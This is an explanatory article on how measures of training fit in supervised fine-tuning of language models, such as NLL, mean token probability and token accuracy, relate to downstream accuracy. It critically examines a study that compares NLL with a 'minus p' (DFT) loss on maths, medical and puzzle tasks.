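# Training-set fit and downstream performance in fine-tuned language models

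## What training fit, prior and downstream performance mean

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model further on example answers. This raises the probability that the model gives to those answers, and engineers usually monitor some version of that probability during training. They want the finished model to correctly answer problems outside the training set. A closer fit to the examples often goes with better answers to those problems, but sometimes with worse ones. Which happens depends partly on how one measures fit and partly on which models one compares.

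### From a base model to a fine-tuned one

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write, the software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, describes how models acquire this ability in a first stage called pretraining. The training program works through an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability, without anyone marking answers right or wrong. The result is called a base model. Given a maths question, it may continue with a solution or with more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another.

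SFT keeps the prediction task but changes the text to prompts paired with the answers that someone wants the model to give. For reasoning models, those answers contain a chain of thought, which is the written steps before the final answer. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* that such answers can run to thousands of tokens and often come from a stronger model. The loss, which training tries to reduce, normally excludes the prompt's tokens. Kopiczko and colleagues leave them out, and Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a common open-source training tool, lists this as the default for data stored as prompts and completions.

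During training, the model predicts each token of the example answer given the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. When it answers a new problem, it must continue from the tokens it has written itself. Training fit therefore doesn't directly measure whether a model can recover from its own mistakes.

### Ways to measure fit

The standard SFT loss is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. For an answer with $N$ target tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and a prompt $x$, it is

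$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token after the prompt and the earlier correct tokens. Lower is better, and zero means certainty about every token. (Some papers write the loss as a sum over tokens. The average is what training software usually reports.) Perplexity is $e^{\text{NLL}}$. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, describe it as a measure of the model's surprise at the true text. A perplexity of 2 is the surprise of one fair coin toss per token. Perplexity always ranks models in the same order as NLL, so it is the same measure on another scale.

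Mean token probability drops the logarithm and takes the plain average of the probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which compares several loss functions, uses this measure of training fit. Token accuracy is an even cruder measure: the share of target tokens that are the model's most likely prediction, regardless of how confident that prediction was. Hugging Face's tool logs it alongside the loss during training.

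All of these are averages over the same list of probabilities, but they are not interchangeable. Suppose an answer has ten tokens. Model A assigns a probability of 0.95 to nine of them and 0.001 to the tenth. Model B assigns 0.85 to the same nine and 0.10 to the tenth. In both models, some wrong token is more probable than the correct tenth token.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Closer fit |
|---|---|---|---|
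| Mean token probability | 0.855 | 0.775 | A |
| NLL | 0.74 | 0.38 | B |
| Perplexity | 2.09 | 1.46 | B |
| Token accuracy | 90% | 90% | equal |

Depending on the measure, A fits better, B does, or neither does. The measures disagree because NLL uses the negative logarithm of each token's probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A single token can therefore raise NLL by any amount, but it can lower the mean token probability of a ten-token answer by at most 0.1. Here the tenth token accounts for 94% of model A's loss. Raising its probability from 0.001 to 0.01 would cut A's NLL by 0.23 and add less than 0.001 to A's mean token probability. Raising the other nine from 0.95 to 0.99 would cut NLL by only 0.04 but add 0.036 to mean token probability.

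One clear advantage of NLL is that it tracks the probability of the whole answer. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.0006 for A and 0.023 for B, so B is about 37 times as likely to write the example answer word for word. But few users need an exact match. A's poor fit on the tenth token is a serious fault if that token is a number the solution depends on, but it doesn't matter if the token is a choice between "so" and "hence". None of the measures in the table can distinguish these two cases, because they all ignore each token's role in the answer.

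NLL also has no fixed scale across datasets. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama base models on four commercial datasets whose answers differed in length by a factor of about twenty. The number of trained tokens explained around 60% of the variation in final loss, while the loss before fine-tuning explained 1 or 2%. An NLL of 0.4 on one dataset and 0.6 on another is therefore very weak evidence of which task a model has learned better.

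Engineers can compute each measure on the answers the model trained on, which gives training fit, or on examples of the same kind that they kept out of training, which gives a held-out figure. Held-out loss, which papers often call validation loss or test loss, is NLL on those held-out examples. Kopiczko and colleagues, for instance, set aside 1,000 random examples for this purpose.

### The prior, and performance on new problems

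A fine-tuned model inherits much from its base model. The prior is the set of probabilities that the base model gives to possible answers before fine-tuning. One can measure its strength by running the base model over the training answers and averaging the token probabilities. When Li and colleagues did this, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the tokens of worked maths solutions an average probability of 0.81. The average was about 0.50 for medical reasoning and about 0.01 for puzzles that spell out words in large letters built from keyboard characters. Maths is therefore a strong-prior task for these models, and the letter puzzles are a weak-prior task.

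A strong prior doesn't guarantee a good score. LLaMA-3.1-8B gave maths solutions an average predicted probability of 0.76 before fine-tuning, only a little below Qwen2.5-Math-7B's figure, yet it averaged under 1% on the five maths benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, compared with 20% for Qwen. Most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict from the earlier ones, so a base model can predict them well without being able to produce a complete solution in a form that the grader accepts. Li and colleagues warn that predicted probability does not always match capability.

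Downstream performance means how well the model does on tasks outside its training set. For problems with definite answers, the usual measure is accuracy. The model writes an answer, and a program or a judge checks it. Kopiczko and colleagues use, among other tests, the American maths competition AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. They draw 16 answers per problem and report the average accuracy and the share of problems solved in at least one of the 16 attempts, which is called pass@16 (pass@k for k attempts). Some researchers measure accuracy without having the model write an answer. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) counts a model as correct when it gives the correct version of a prompt a lower perplexity than the incorrect version. This kind of accuracy is much closer to the training loss than accuracy on answers the model has to write.

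Whether a fine-tuned model has improved also depends on which new problems it is tested on. In-domain accuracy is accuracy on new problems of the kind in the fine-tuning data, and out-of-domain accuracy is accuracy on other kinds. Fine-tuning can raise one and lower the other. After their longest runs, O'Neill and colleagues found that fine-tuning had raised the score on the trained task by 0.32 to 0.66 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for three of their four tasks, with little change on the fourth, where the base model already did well. Each trained model's average score fell on every task it wasn't trained on, by between 0.05 and 0.44.

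### Which models to compare

The relationship between fit and accuracy can depend on whether we compare points in one training run, several ways of training one model, or several base models, even when the data are the same.

Within a single training run, engineers compare saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, to see whether the later ones, which usually fit the training data more closely, also solve more problems. Veličković and colleagues did this with a small model that they trained from scratch to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training (up to 16 bits), lower loss went closely with higher scores, with a correlation of -0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation turned positive, and the checkpoint with the best score had one of the worst losses. This toy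 task is far from fine-tuning a large model, but it shows that, within the same run, lower loss can go with better scores on one test and worse scores on another.

The next comparison holds the base model and the dataset fixed and varies the recipe: the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), the batch size (the number of examples per update), the loss function, or the number of passes through the data. O'Neill and colleagues graded more than 200 fine-tuned versions of two base models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose recipes differed in learning rate and batch size. They analyzed full fine-tuning separately from LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Within each combination of base model and method, versions with lower held-out loss tended to score higher. The rank correlations ran from -0.38 to -0.88, where -1 would mean that ranking the versions from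 lowest to highest loss exactly matched ranking them from highest to lowest score. This is decent support for picking a recipe by held-out loss, but the conditions were favorable because the training answers had already passed the same evaluation that later graded the models. The result also covers only learning rate and batch size. It may not apply to changes in the loss function, which change the measure of fit that training improves, and models A and B could well have been trained with different loss functions.

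The link is weaker across base models. O'Neill and colleagues measured the loss and score of all nine base models on the same held-out examples before any fine-tuning. Within each family, lower loss went with higher scores on every dataset, but the correlation shrank to -0.35 when the families were pooled. On some tasks, the Llama models had both lower loss and lower scores than Qwen models of similar size. This may be partly because the two families split text into tokens differently, so their average losses per token are not quite comparable.

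A pooled correlation can even have the opposite sign from the correlation within each group. Suppose that stronger base models both fit the training answers better and solve more problems, but that extra training on any one of them improves its fit and lowers its accuracy. Better fit then goes with higher accuracy across base models but with lower accuracy within each run. Someone deciding when to stop a run needs the within-run correlation.

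### The gap between training and test

Textbook theory links fit on the training data to performance on new data through the generalisation gap. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, write the classical identity as

$$\text{test error} = \text{training error} + (\text{test error} - \text{training error}),$$

where the bracket is the gap. If the gap is small, training error is a good estimate of test error, and the model that fits better will normally do better on new examples too. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, classical theory expects a small gap when the model is simple and the data abundant. It expects the gap to grow as models become more complex or examples fewer. Large neural networks can fit even arbitrary labels, and for such models the chapter's conclusion is modest: low training error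 on its own certifies nothing about new data, good or bad. In the extreme case of zero training error, the gap simply *is* the test error, and the identity has stopped helping.

This is why the number of passes through the data matters. The first time a model is trained on an example, its parameters don't yet depend on that example, so the loss recorded before the update is in effect a held-out loss. During a single pass over fresh data, the training curve is therefore a valid but noisy estimate of performance on new examples from the same source. By the second pass, the model has already been adjusted to every example. Each further pass can lower the training loss by fitting accidents of those particular answers, such as odd phrasings and mistakes, and that improvement doesn't carry over to new examples.

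A large gap between training and test performance does not prove harm. Nakkiran and colleagues trained image classifiers for the same number of steps on either 50,000 images repeated 100 times or 5 million images seen once. The models trained on repeated data could show a large gap, but their test error was close to that of the models that saw only fresh images. Across 500 randomly chosen network designs, the difference was often within 3 percentage points. The error measure was one minus the probability given to the correct label, which is the image counterpart of mean token probability. The main effect of repetition was to make the training figure uninformative, and it did little damage to the classifier. These networks started from random parameters, so the result may not apply to fine-tuning, but Kopiczko and colleagues report that in fine-tuning, accuracy on reasoning problems improved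 over repeated passes while held-out loss rose.

Starting from a pretrained model may also narrow the gap. Song, Li and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models*, using a result known as a PAC-Bayes bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training examples,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[R] \le \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\hat R] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

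Here $\hat R$ is the error on the training set and $R$ the error on new data. $P$ is a distribution over parameter settings chosen before seeing the examples, $Q$ is the distribution after training, and the KL term measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$. (This "prior" $P$ is over parameters, whereas the base model's prior is over answers.) Song and colleagues argue that pretraining has already ruled out parameter settings that cannot handle language, so fine-tuning moves $Q$ less far from $P$ and the bound is tighter. The formula also gives a reason to distrust repeated passes over the data, which can lower $\hat R$ and increase the distance from $P$ but do not increase the number of examples, $n$. The bound is limited as a guarantee for SFT because the version that Song and colleagues use assumes an error between 0 and 1, which fits one minus the token probability but not NLL, and because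 their evidence for the effect of pretraining is indirect, based on the shape of the loss surface and the pattern of gradients.

This theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and that error is measured the same way on both. Held-out loss meets those conditions reasonably well, but benchmark accuracy usually doesn't. Kopiczko and colleagues, for example, fine-tune on a mixture of maths, code, instruction-following and general conversation, and test on competition problems and graduate-level science questions, grading only the final answer. A small generalisation gap would mean that their models predict the next token of similar example answers about as well as they predict the training ones. The bound does not cover whether those models reach the right number on an AIME problem.

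## A direct comparison on strong-prior and weak-prior tasks

Theory doesn't settle whether fitting example answers more closely makes a model more accurate on new problems, so the question has to be tested. For several tasks and base models, Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the same data with two different losses and compared the accuracy of the results. In two cases they also measured how well the fine-tuned models predicted the answers they were trained on. The study first came out in October 2025, and an expanded version appeared at the machine learning conference ICML 2026.

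An alternative loss beat NLL by a wide margin on maths, where the prior is strong, but NLL did better on puzzles that the base models could not read. In both cases, the loss that gave higher accuracy also gave the higher mean token probability on the training set. This is much weaker evidence than it seems that better training fit goes with higher accuracy.

### Two losses and three tasks

The alternative loss, "minus p", is the negative mean token probability, so training with it directly maximises that measure of fit.

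As models A and B showed, NLL depends heavily on the least likely tokens. Minus p counts a rise of 0.01 in a token's probability the same, whatever the starting probability. Li and colleagues call NLL a prior-averse objective because most of the learning comes from tokens to which the model gives low probability, and they call minus p prior-leaning because most of the learning comes from tokens to which the model already gives substantial probability. Under minus p, a token with a probability near zero has almost no effect on the update.

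For maths, they trained on 67,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection. For medicine, they used about 23,000 questions with written reasoning. For the weak-prior task, they generated 40,000 of the keyboard-character letter puzzles, which they call figfont puzzles. Each task had four base models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeekMath families. Every run lasted one epoch, which is a single pass through the data, and both losses used the same learning rate. (Li and colleagues had first tried eight learning rates on one model per task, and saw no notable change in performance over most of that range.)

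The tasks differed in prior strength in a similar way across base models. Mean token probabilities were 0.76 to 0.81 in maths and 0.50 to 0.59 in medicine. In the puzzles, the mean was 0.07 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.01 for the other three models. That small advantage may matter, since Qwen2.5-7B was the only model that learned the puzzles to any useful degree.

The tasks differ in answer length and grading as well as in prior strength. A maths solution can run to hundreds of tokens, of which the grader checks only the final answer, whereas a puzzle answer is a single word and the strict score requires every character to be correct. Fitting the answer tokens is therefore much closer to getting the answer right in the puzzles than in maths.

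### Accuracy under each loss

All scores below are percentages. The maths scores are averages over five benchmarks, and the medical scores are averages over ten. The puzzle scores are the share of exact matches on 20,000 new puzzles.

| Task | Base model | Before training | NLL | Minus p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Maths | DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 19.1 |
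| Maths | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| Maths | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 19.5 | 38.0 | 36.3 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.6 | 35.1 | 35.0 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Puzzles | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Puzzles | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
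| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |

All four maths models did better with minus p than with NLL. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NLL added only 2.4 points to the base model's average, while minus p added 16.3. On American competition problems, NLL lowered the base model's accuracy from 6.0% to 2.7% on AIME 2024 and from 24.7% to 22.5% on the easier AMC 2023. Minus p raised the two scores to 8.8% and 41.1%. Some of the AIME figures rest on very few correct answers, since the 2024 set has 30 problems and each model made 16 attempts at each. LLaMA-3.1-8B's score of 0.21% with NLL amounts to one correct answer in 480 attempts. But the gap between the losses also appears on the larger benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on AIME.

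Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had already found nearly the same gap in *On the Generalization of SFT*. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's NLL by the model's current probability for that token, which produces the same updates as minus p. After training on 100,000 NuminaMath-CoT examples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 23.6% with NLL and 37.2% with DFT. Li and colleagues took most of their maths setup from this work, so the agreement shows that the numbers are reproducible but does not rule out a flaw in the shared test procedure.

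Other losses that limit the influence of unlikely tokens also help in maths. Li and colleagues found that NLL did about as well as minus p once they left out tokens with a probability below 0.2. *Don't Force the Fit* describes a loss that caps the influence of low-probability tokens and reports better reasoning across a range of model sizes.

In medicine, the averages under the two losses differ by at most 1.7 points, which Li and colleagues attribute to statistical variation. Larger differences on some individual tests mostly cancel out in these averages. On the medical questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 44.9% with minus p and 32.1% with NLL. On the four-option version of MedBullets, a set of clinical questions, it scored 42.2% with minus p and 52.3% with NLL. The smaller Llama model showed the same pattern on both tests. The GPQA portion is small and the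 results have no error bars, so these differences could be partly luck, but the two losses may well have produced rather different models with similar averages.

On the puzzles, NLL scored highest for all four models, but its lead was little more than a point for three of them, and only Qwen2.5-7B solved a meaningful share. Li and colleagues also measured Jaro-Winkler similarity, which gives partial credit for the right characters in roughly the right places. On this measure, scored out of 100, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 44.9 to 82.5 with NLL and fell to 10.2 with minus p.

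Minus p lowered the similarity score of all four models from between 30 and 45 to about 10 or less. LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both ended on exactly 10.15. A tie to two decimal places over 20,000 puzzles is unlikely unless both models had collapsed into giving the same stock output or someone copied a number into the wrong column. Either way, minus p failed to teach the puzzles and made the models' output worse. *Navigating the Pareto Frontier of Alignment* offers a likely reason for the failure to learn. DFT's updates nearly vanish on tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, so it is a poor way to teach a model anything new.

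### Code, languages, chat and larger models

The ICML version of the study adds several tasks, most of which fit the same pattern. In coding, another strong-prior area, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 75,000 examples. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 63.6% to 74.7% with NLL and to 77.8% with minus p. Minus p scored higher than NLL on all four, but its average advantage was about 3 points, far less than the 14 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

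The second weak-prior task was to answer multiple-choice questions in seven languages that the base models barely knew, including Yoruba, Telugu and Nepali, after training on 95,000 examples in those languages. LLaMA-3.1-8B's score rose from 7.1% to 16.1% with NLL and to 11.5% with minus p. Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 7.7% to 16.2% with NLL and to 13.3% with minus p. NLL scored higher than minus p in every language on both models, although by only 0.2 points for Qwen in Wolof. This test is more informative than the puzzles because minus p did raise the averages here. However, the scores are low, given that the questions have up to ten options and guessing would get about 10%. Some of the improvement may also come from learning to give an answer in the expected format.

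Li and colleagues also looked for the switch between losses within one task by varying the size of the base model. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 140,000 general instructions and compared the responses on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model picks the better of two responses. After correcting for response length, the minus-p version won 41.0% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. They attribute the trend to stronger priors in larger models and write that only the scale of the base model changed, but their appendix lists different training settings for each size. The learning rate fell by a factor of 50, from 5e-5 for the smallest model to 1e-6 for the largest, and the batch size fell from 8 to 2. A lower learning rate keeps a model closer to its prior whatever the loss, so the trend could have more than one cause. In a similar maths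 sweep from 3 to 32 billion parameters, minus p's advantage grew with size. The learning rates there varied by a factor of five at most, so this sweep is somewhat better evidence for the role of the base model.

One added experiment fits the theory badly. Qwen2.5-7B scored 81% on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, without fine-tuning. That suggests a strong prior, yet NLL reached 91.0% and minus p only 86.2%. When Li and colleagues corrupted some of the training labels, NLL fell to 27.2%, roughly the level of guessing, while minus p stayed at 85.0%. The 14-billion-parameter model behaved in the same way. Li and colleagues label the clean version of this task "model-weak" and the corrupted version "model-strong", although the base model and the test questions are identical. The quality of the training answers, not the strength of the prior, therefore decided which loss did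 better. The fall to 27.2% is also surprisingly large, given that they describe the label noise as small. Errors in the maths solutions may also account for part of minus p's advantage on the maths tasks.

### Fit to the training answers

Li and colleagues measured the mean token probability on the training answers before and after fine-tuning, for one base model on maths and one on the puzzles. The table combines these measurements with the same models' test scores.

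| | Before training | NLL | Minus p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B** | | | |
| Mean token probability, training set | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Average accuracy | 15.0% | 17.0% | 32.8% |
| **Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
| Mean token probability, training set | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Exact match | 0% | 35.2% | 0% |
| Similarity score | 44.9 | 82.5 | 10.2 |

In both tasks, the loss with the better accuracy also gave the closer fit by mean token probability, so that measure alone would have been enough to pick the more accurate of the two finished models. Li and colleagues conclude that the match between the loss and the base model's prior governs both accuracy on new problems and fit to the training data.

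But the changes in accuracy were not proportional to the changes in token probability. In maths, NLL raised mean token probability by 0.03 over the base model, to 0.83, and accuracy rose by 2 points. Minus-p raised the mean by a similar amount again, to 0.87, and accuracy was almost 16 points higher than with NLL. The mean probability of the training tokens therefore explains little of the minus-p model's advantage in maths.

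### How much the agreement proves

Mean token probability favours minus p as a measure of fit, because minus p maximises it directly. In maths, the base model also already assigned high probability to most of the tokens, which suits this loss, so minus p was almost certain to score higher than NLL.

Measuring fit by NLL instead of mean token probability could reverse the order of the two models. As an invented example, if the NLL-trained model gives 98% of the training tokens a probability of 0.846 each and the other 2% a probability of 0.05, and the minus-p model gives the same two groups 0.888 and 0.001, the mean token probabilities are 0.83 and 0.87, exactly as Li and colleagues measured. But the NLL is 0.22 for the first model and 0.25 for the second, so the less accurate model has the closer fit. Something similar probably happened in the real models. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary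 SFT had raised token probabilities across the board, while DFT had raised some and lowered others, leaving a larger share of tokens poorly fitted. Those tokens hardly affect the mean probability but can dominate NLL.

The puzzle result was not guaranteed in advance, because NLL beat minus p on minus p's own measure. But minus p barely learned the task. The NLL model solved a third of the puzzles and the minus p model solved none, so one would expect the NLL model to fit the training answers better under almost any theory. The puzzle comparison therefore doesn't show whether fit can rank two models that have both learned something, which is a harder question.

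On the puzzles, minus p improved fit but made the output worse. Compared with the base model, it raised mean token probability from 0.07 to 0.32, but the similarity score fell from 44.9 to 10.2 and exact matches stayed at zero. The minus-p model may have learned only the predictable parts of the answers. If a typical answer consists of two word pieces and an end-of-answer marker, a model that gives the marker a probability near 1 and the word pieces probabilities near 0 would have a mean token probability of about a third. Li and colleagues don't break the figure down by token, so this is a guess, but it shows how the average can rise without the model getting any better at reading the puzzles.

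The study also reports training fit for only two fine-tuned models in each of two tasks, which gives just two comparisons between losses. If fit and accuracy were unrelated, they would still agree in both comparisons one time in four. Figures for medicine would have helped, because the losses tied on average accuracy there, and a clear difference in fit would have shown that fit can change without much effect on accuracy. Figures for the seven languages would have been more useful still. Both losses improved the averages there, but NLL improved them more, so the figures would have shown whether the better loss also fits more closely when neither model has failed to learn.

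All the models had also seen each training example only once, so they had little chance to memorise particular answers. The fit figures don't show whether further passes would raise fit and accuracy together, or whether models trained with minus p would eventually have started to learn the puzzles.

Finally, Li and colleagues generated the test answers differently across tasks. In maths they sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which draws each token with the probability that the model gives it. In medicine and the puzzles they used a temperature of 0 (greedy decoding), which always takes the most likely token. Sampling at 1.0 favours a model with sharper predictions, because such a model produces fewer stray tokens over a long solution, even if its top choices are no better than its rival's. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) makes the general point that sampling fine-tuned models at one fixed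 temperature cannot distinguish a better model from one that is merely more confident. Minus p rewards confidence in tokens that are already likely, so it may have gained a good deal from sampling at 1.0 in maths. Wu and colleagues also sampled at 1.0, so their replication has the same problem.

Temperature also complicates the comparison between tasks. Minus p had its largest advantage in the maths tests, which used sampling, and lost that advantage in the medical tests, which used greedy decoding. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the prior. They may be right, but the change in decoding method could also have contributed.

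Wu and colleagues' training curves give some reason to take the sharpness explanation seriously. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT passed ordinary SFT's best accuracy on most benchmarks within the first 10 to 20 updates. At 256 examples per update, that is at most about 5,000 worked solutions. A model is unlikely to learn much new maths from so few examples, but it could quite easily learn to commit to its most likely tokens or to set out answers in the form the grader accepts. *PriFT* (2026) reports results that also fit this explanation. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT did well with only a few attempts per problem but gained less from extra attempts than the other methods did, as one would expect if the model kept producing similar solutions. These results don't show that the whole 14-point gap comes from sharper predictions, and a sharper model that gives more correct answers is still useful to someone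 who samples at temperature 1.0.

### What a stronger test would measure

Much of the uncertainty could be removed without new training by scoring the same models on NLL and token accuracy as well as mean token probability, for both training and held-out answers. Token accuracy would be especially useful in maths. If the two models usually have the same top choice and the minus p model is only more confident in it, their token accuracies will be close. If training with minus p has improved the top choices, that model's token accuracy should be higher.

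The maths tests should also be repeated with greedy decoding. Making every prediction sharper or flatter by the same factor leaves the most likely token unchanged, so it can't raise greedy accuracy. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) uses a finer control for cases where sampling matters. It rescales one model's predictions until their average entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) matches the other model's, then samples answers from both. In that study, this was equivalent to lowering the NLL-trained model's temperature by about 7.5%. If minus p kept most of its lead in maths after such a correction, sharpness could not be the main explanation.

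More losses would help too, and Li and colleagues have already done most of the work. They trained models with a whole family of losses,

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha},$$

which approaches NLL as $\alpha$ approaches zero and is equivalent to minus p at $\alpha = 1$. They tried 19 values from 0.1 to 10 on both maths and the puzzles. Maths accuracy rose until $\alpha$ was near 1 and then stayed roughly level, while puzzle performance was best at 0.1 and dropped quickly as $\alpha$ approached 1. But they report mean token probability only for NLL and minus p. Computing it, along with NLL, for all of these models would replace a single pair in each task with a curve, and would show whether fit still tracks accuracy among losses that all manage to learn.

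The most informative outcome would be if the two measures of fit disagreed in maths. The minus-p model might stay ahead under greedy decoding but have a higher NLL on its own training answers. For the same two models, closer fit would then go with better accuracy when measured by greedy decoding and with worse accuracy when measured by NLL.

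## How the loss function decides which tokens are fitted

Two models trained on the same answers with different losses can fit different tokens, because each loss concentrates training on different ones. A short calculation gives the influence of every token under NLL, minus p and the losses in between. It also shows where training with each loss would eventually lead, and why minus p can produce a higher mean token probability but a worse match to the data.

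### The weight on each token

At every position, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If $z$ is the target token's logit and $p$ its probability, then $dp/dz = p(1-p)$.

The losses in the α sweep, $f_\alpha(p) = (1-p^\alpha)/\alpha$, have slope $-p^{\alpha-1}$. By the chain rule, a small step of gradient descent pushes the target's logit up in proportion to

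$$-\frac{df_\alpha}{dz} = p^{\alpha-1}\cdot p(1-p) = p^\alpha(1-p).$$

Li and colleagues use this quantity as the weight of a token in training. It becomes $1-p$ for NLL and $p(1-p)$ for minus p.

| Loss | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight peaks at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL (α → 0) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 | p = 0 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.10 | p = 0.09 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.35 | 0.095 | p = 0.33 |
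| Minus p (α = 1) | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.09 | p = 0.5 |
| α = 10 | about 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0005 | 0.035 | p = 0.91 |

NLL and minus p give almost the same weight to a token with probability 0.9, but at 0.01 the weight under NLL is 100 times as large. In the earlier example, Model A's answer has nine tokens at 0.95 and one at 0.001. The unlikely token accounts for 69% of the answer's total weight under NLL and 0.2% under minus p.

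The relative weights that a loss gives to tokens matter more than their absolute sizes. Li and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so shrinking every token's weight by the same factor changes little. If all the tokens in a puzzle answer had a probability of 0.01, a model trained with minus p might still learn them at a reasonable speed. Minus p works poorly when a few easy tokens, such as an end-of-answer marker, supply nearly all of the gradient.

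### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

DFT produces the same updates as minus p because $\nabla \log p = \nabla p/p$, so the gradient of $-p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $-\log p$. Wu and colleagues write the weighted loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t.$$

The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, marks a weight that the training software treats as a constant when it computes the gradient. Without the stop-gradient, the loss would be $-p\log p$, which is zero at both $p=0$ and $p=1$ and highest at $p \approx 0.37$, so training would lower the probability of any target token that started below 0.37.

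Wu and colleagues arrived at DFT by rewriting the NLL gradient in the form used in reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own answers and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. In the rewritten gradient, the reward is 1 for reproducing the example exactly, multiplied by one over the probability of doing so. That multiplier becomes very large for unlikely answers, so DFT cancels it. Unlike reinforcement learning, DFT trains on the same fixed examples as ordinary SFT.

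The derivation of DFT starts from the probability of the whole answer, but the method used in practice weights each token separately. When Wu and colleagues tried both on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, weighting by whole-answer probability left the maths average at 15.8%, about the same as the base model's 15.9%, while token weights raised it to 31.6%. Whole-answer weighting failed because it leaves almost no training signal. For example, a 300-token solution in which every token has a probability of 0.9 has an overall probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Token-level DFT therefore maximises the average token probability, whereas minimising NLL maximises the probability of the complete answer.

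### What each loss converges to

Suppose that many training examples reach the same point in a text and then continue differently. Let $r_v$ be the share that continue with token $v$, and $q_v$ the probability that the model gives to it. The average loss is $\sum_v r_v(1-q_v^\alpha)/\alpha$. For α between 0 and 1, minimising it while keeping the probabilities summed to 1 requires $r_v q_v^{\alpha-1}$ to be the same for every token, which gives

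$$q_v = \frac{r_v^{1/(1-\alpha)}}{\sum_u r_u^{1/(1-\alpha)}}.$$

As α approaches zero, the exponent approaches 1 and the model's probabilities match the data ($q = r$). A larger α exaggerates the differences between common and rare continuations. At α = 1, the average loss is $1-\sum_v r_v q_v$, which is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the most common token.

The table shows these end points when 60% of the examples continue one way and 40% another.

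| Loss | Final probabilities | Mean token probability | NLL | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 60% |
| α = 0.5 | 0.69, 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 60% |
| α = 0.9 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.597 | 1.64 | 60% |
| Minus p | 1, 0 | 0.60 | infinite | 60% |

The −p loss raises mean token probability from 0.52 to 0.60 by moving all probability away from the second continuation. A higher mean probability can therefore mean a worse match to the training distribution. NLL increases when the second continuation loses its probability, but token accuracy does not change.

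Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so the end point for a given α is the distribution produced by training with NLL and then sampling at temperature $1-\alpha$. Minus p corresponds to temperature 0, or greedy decoding. In this idealised setting, NLL and minus p would give identical greedy answers, and all of minus p's advantage at temperature 1.0 would come from its sharper distribution.

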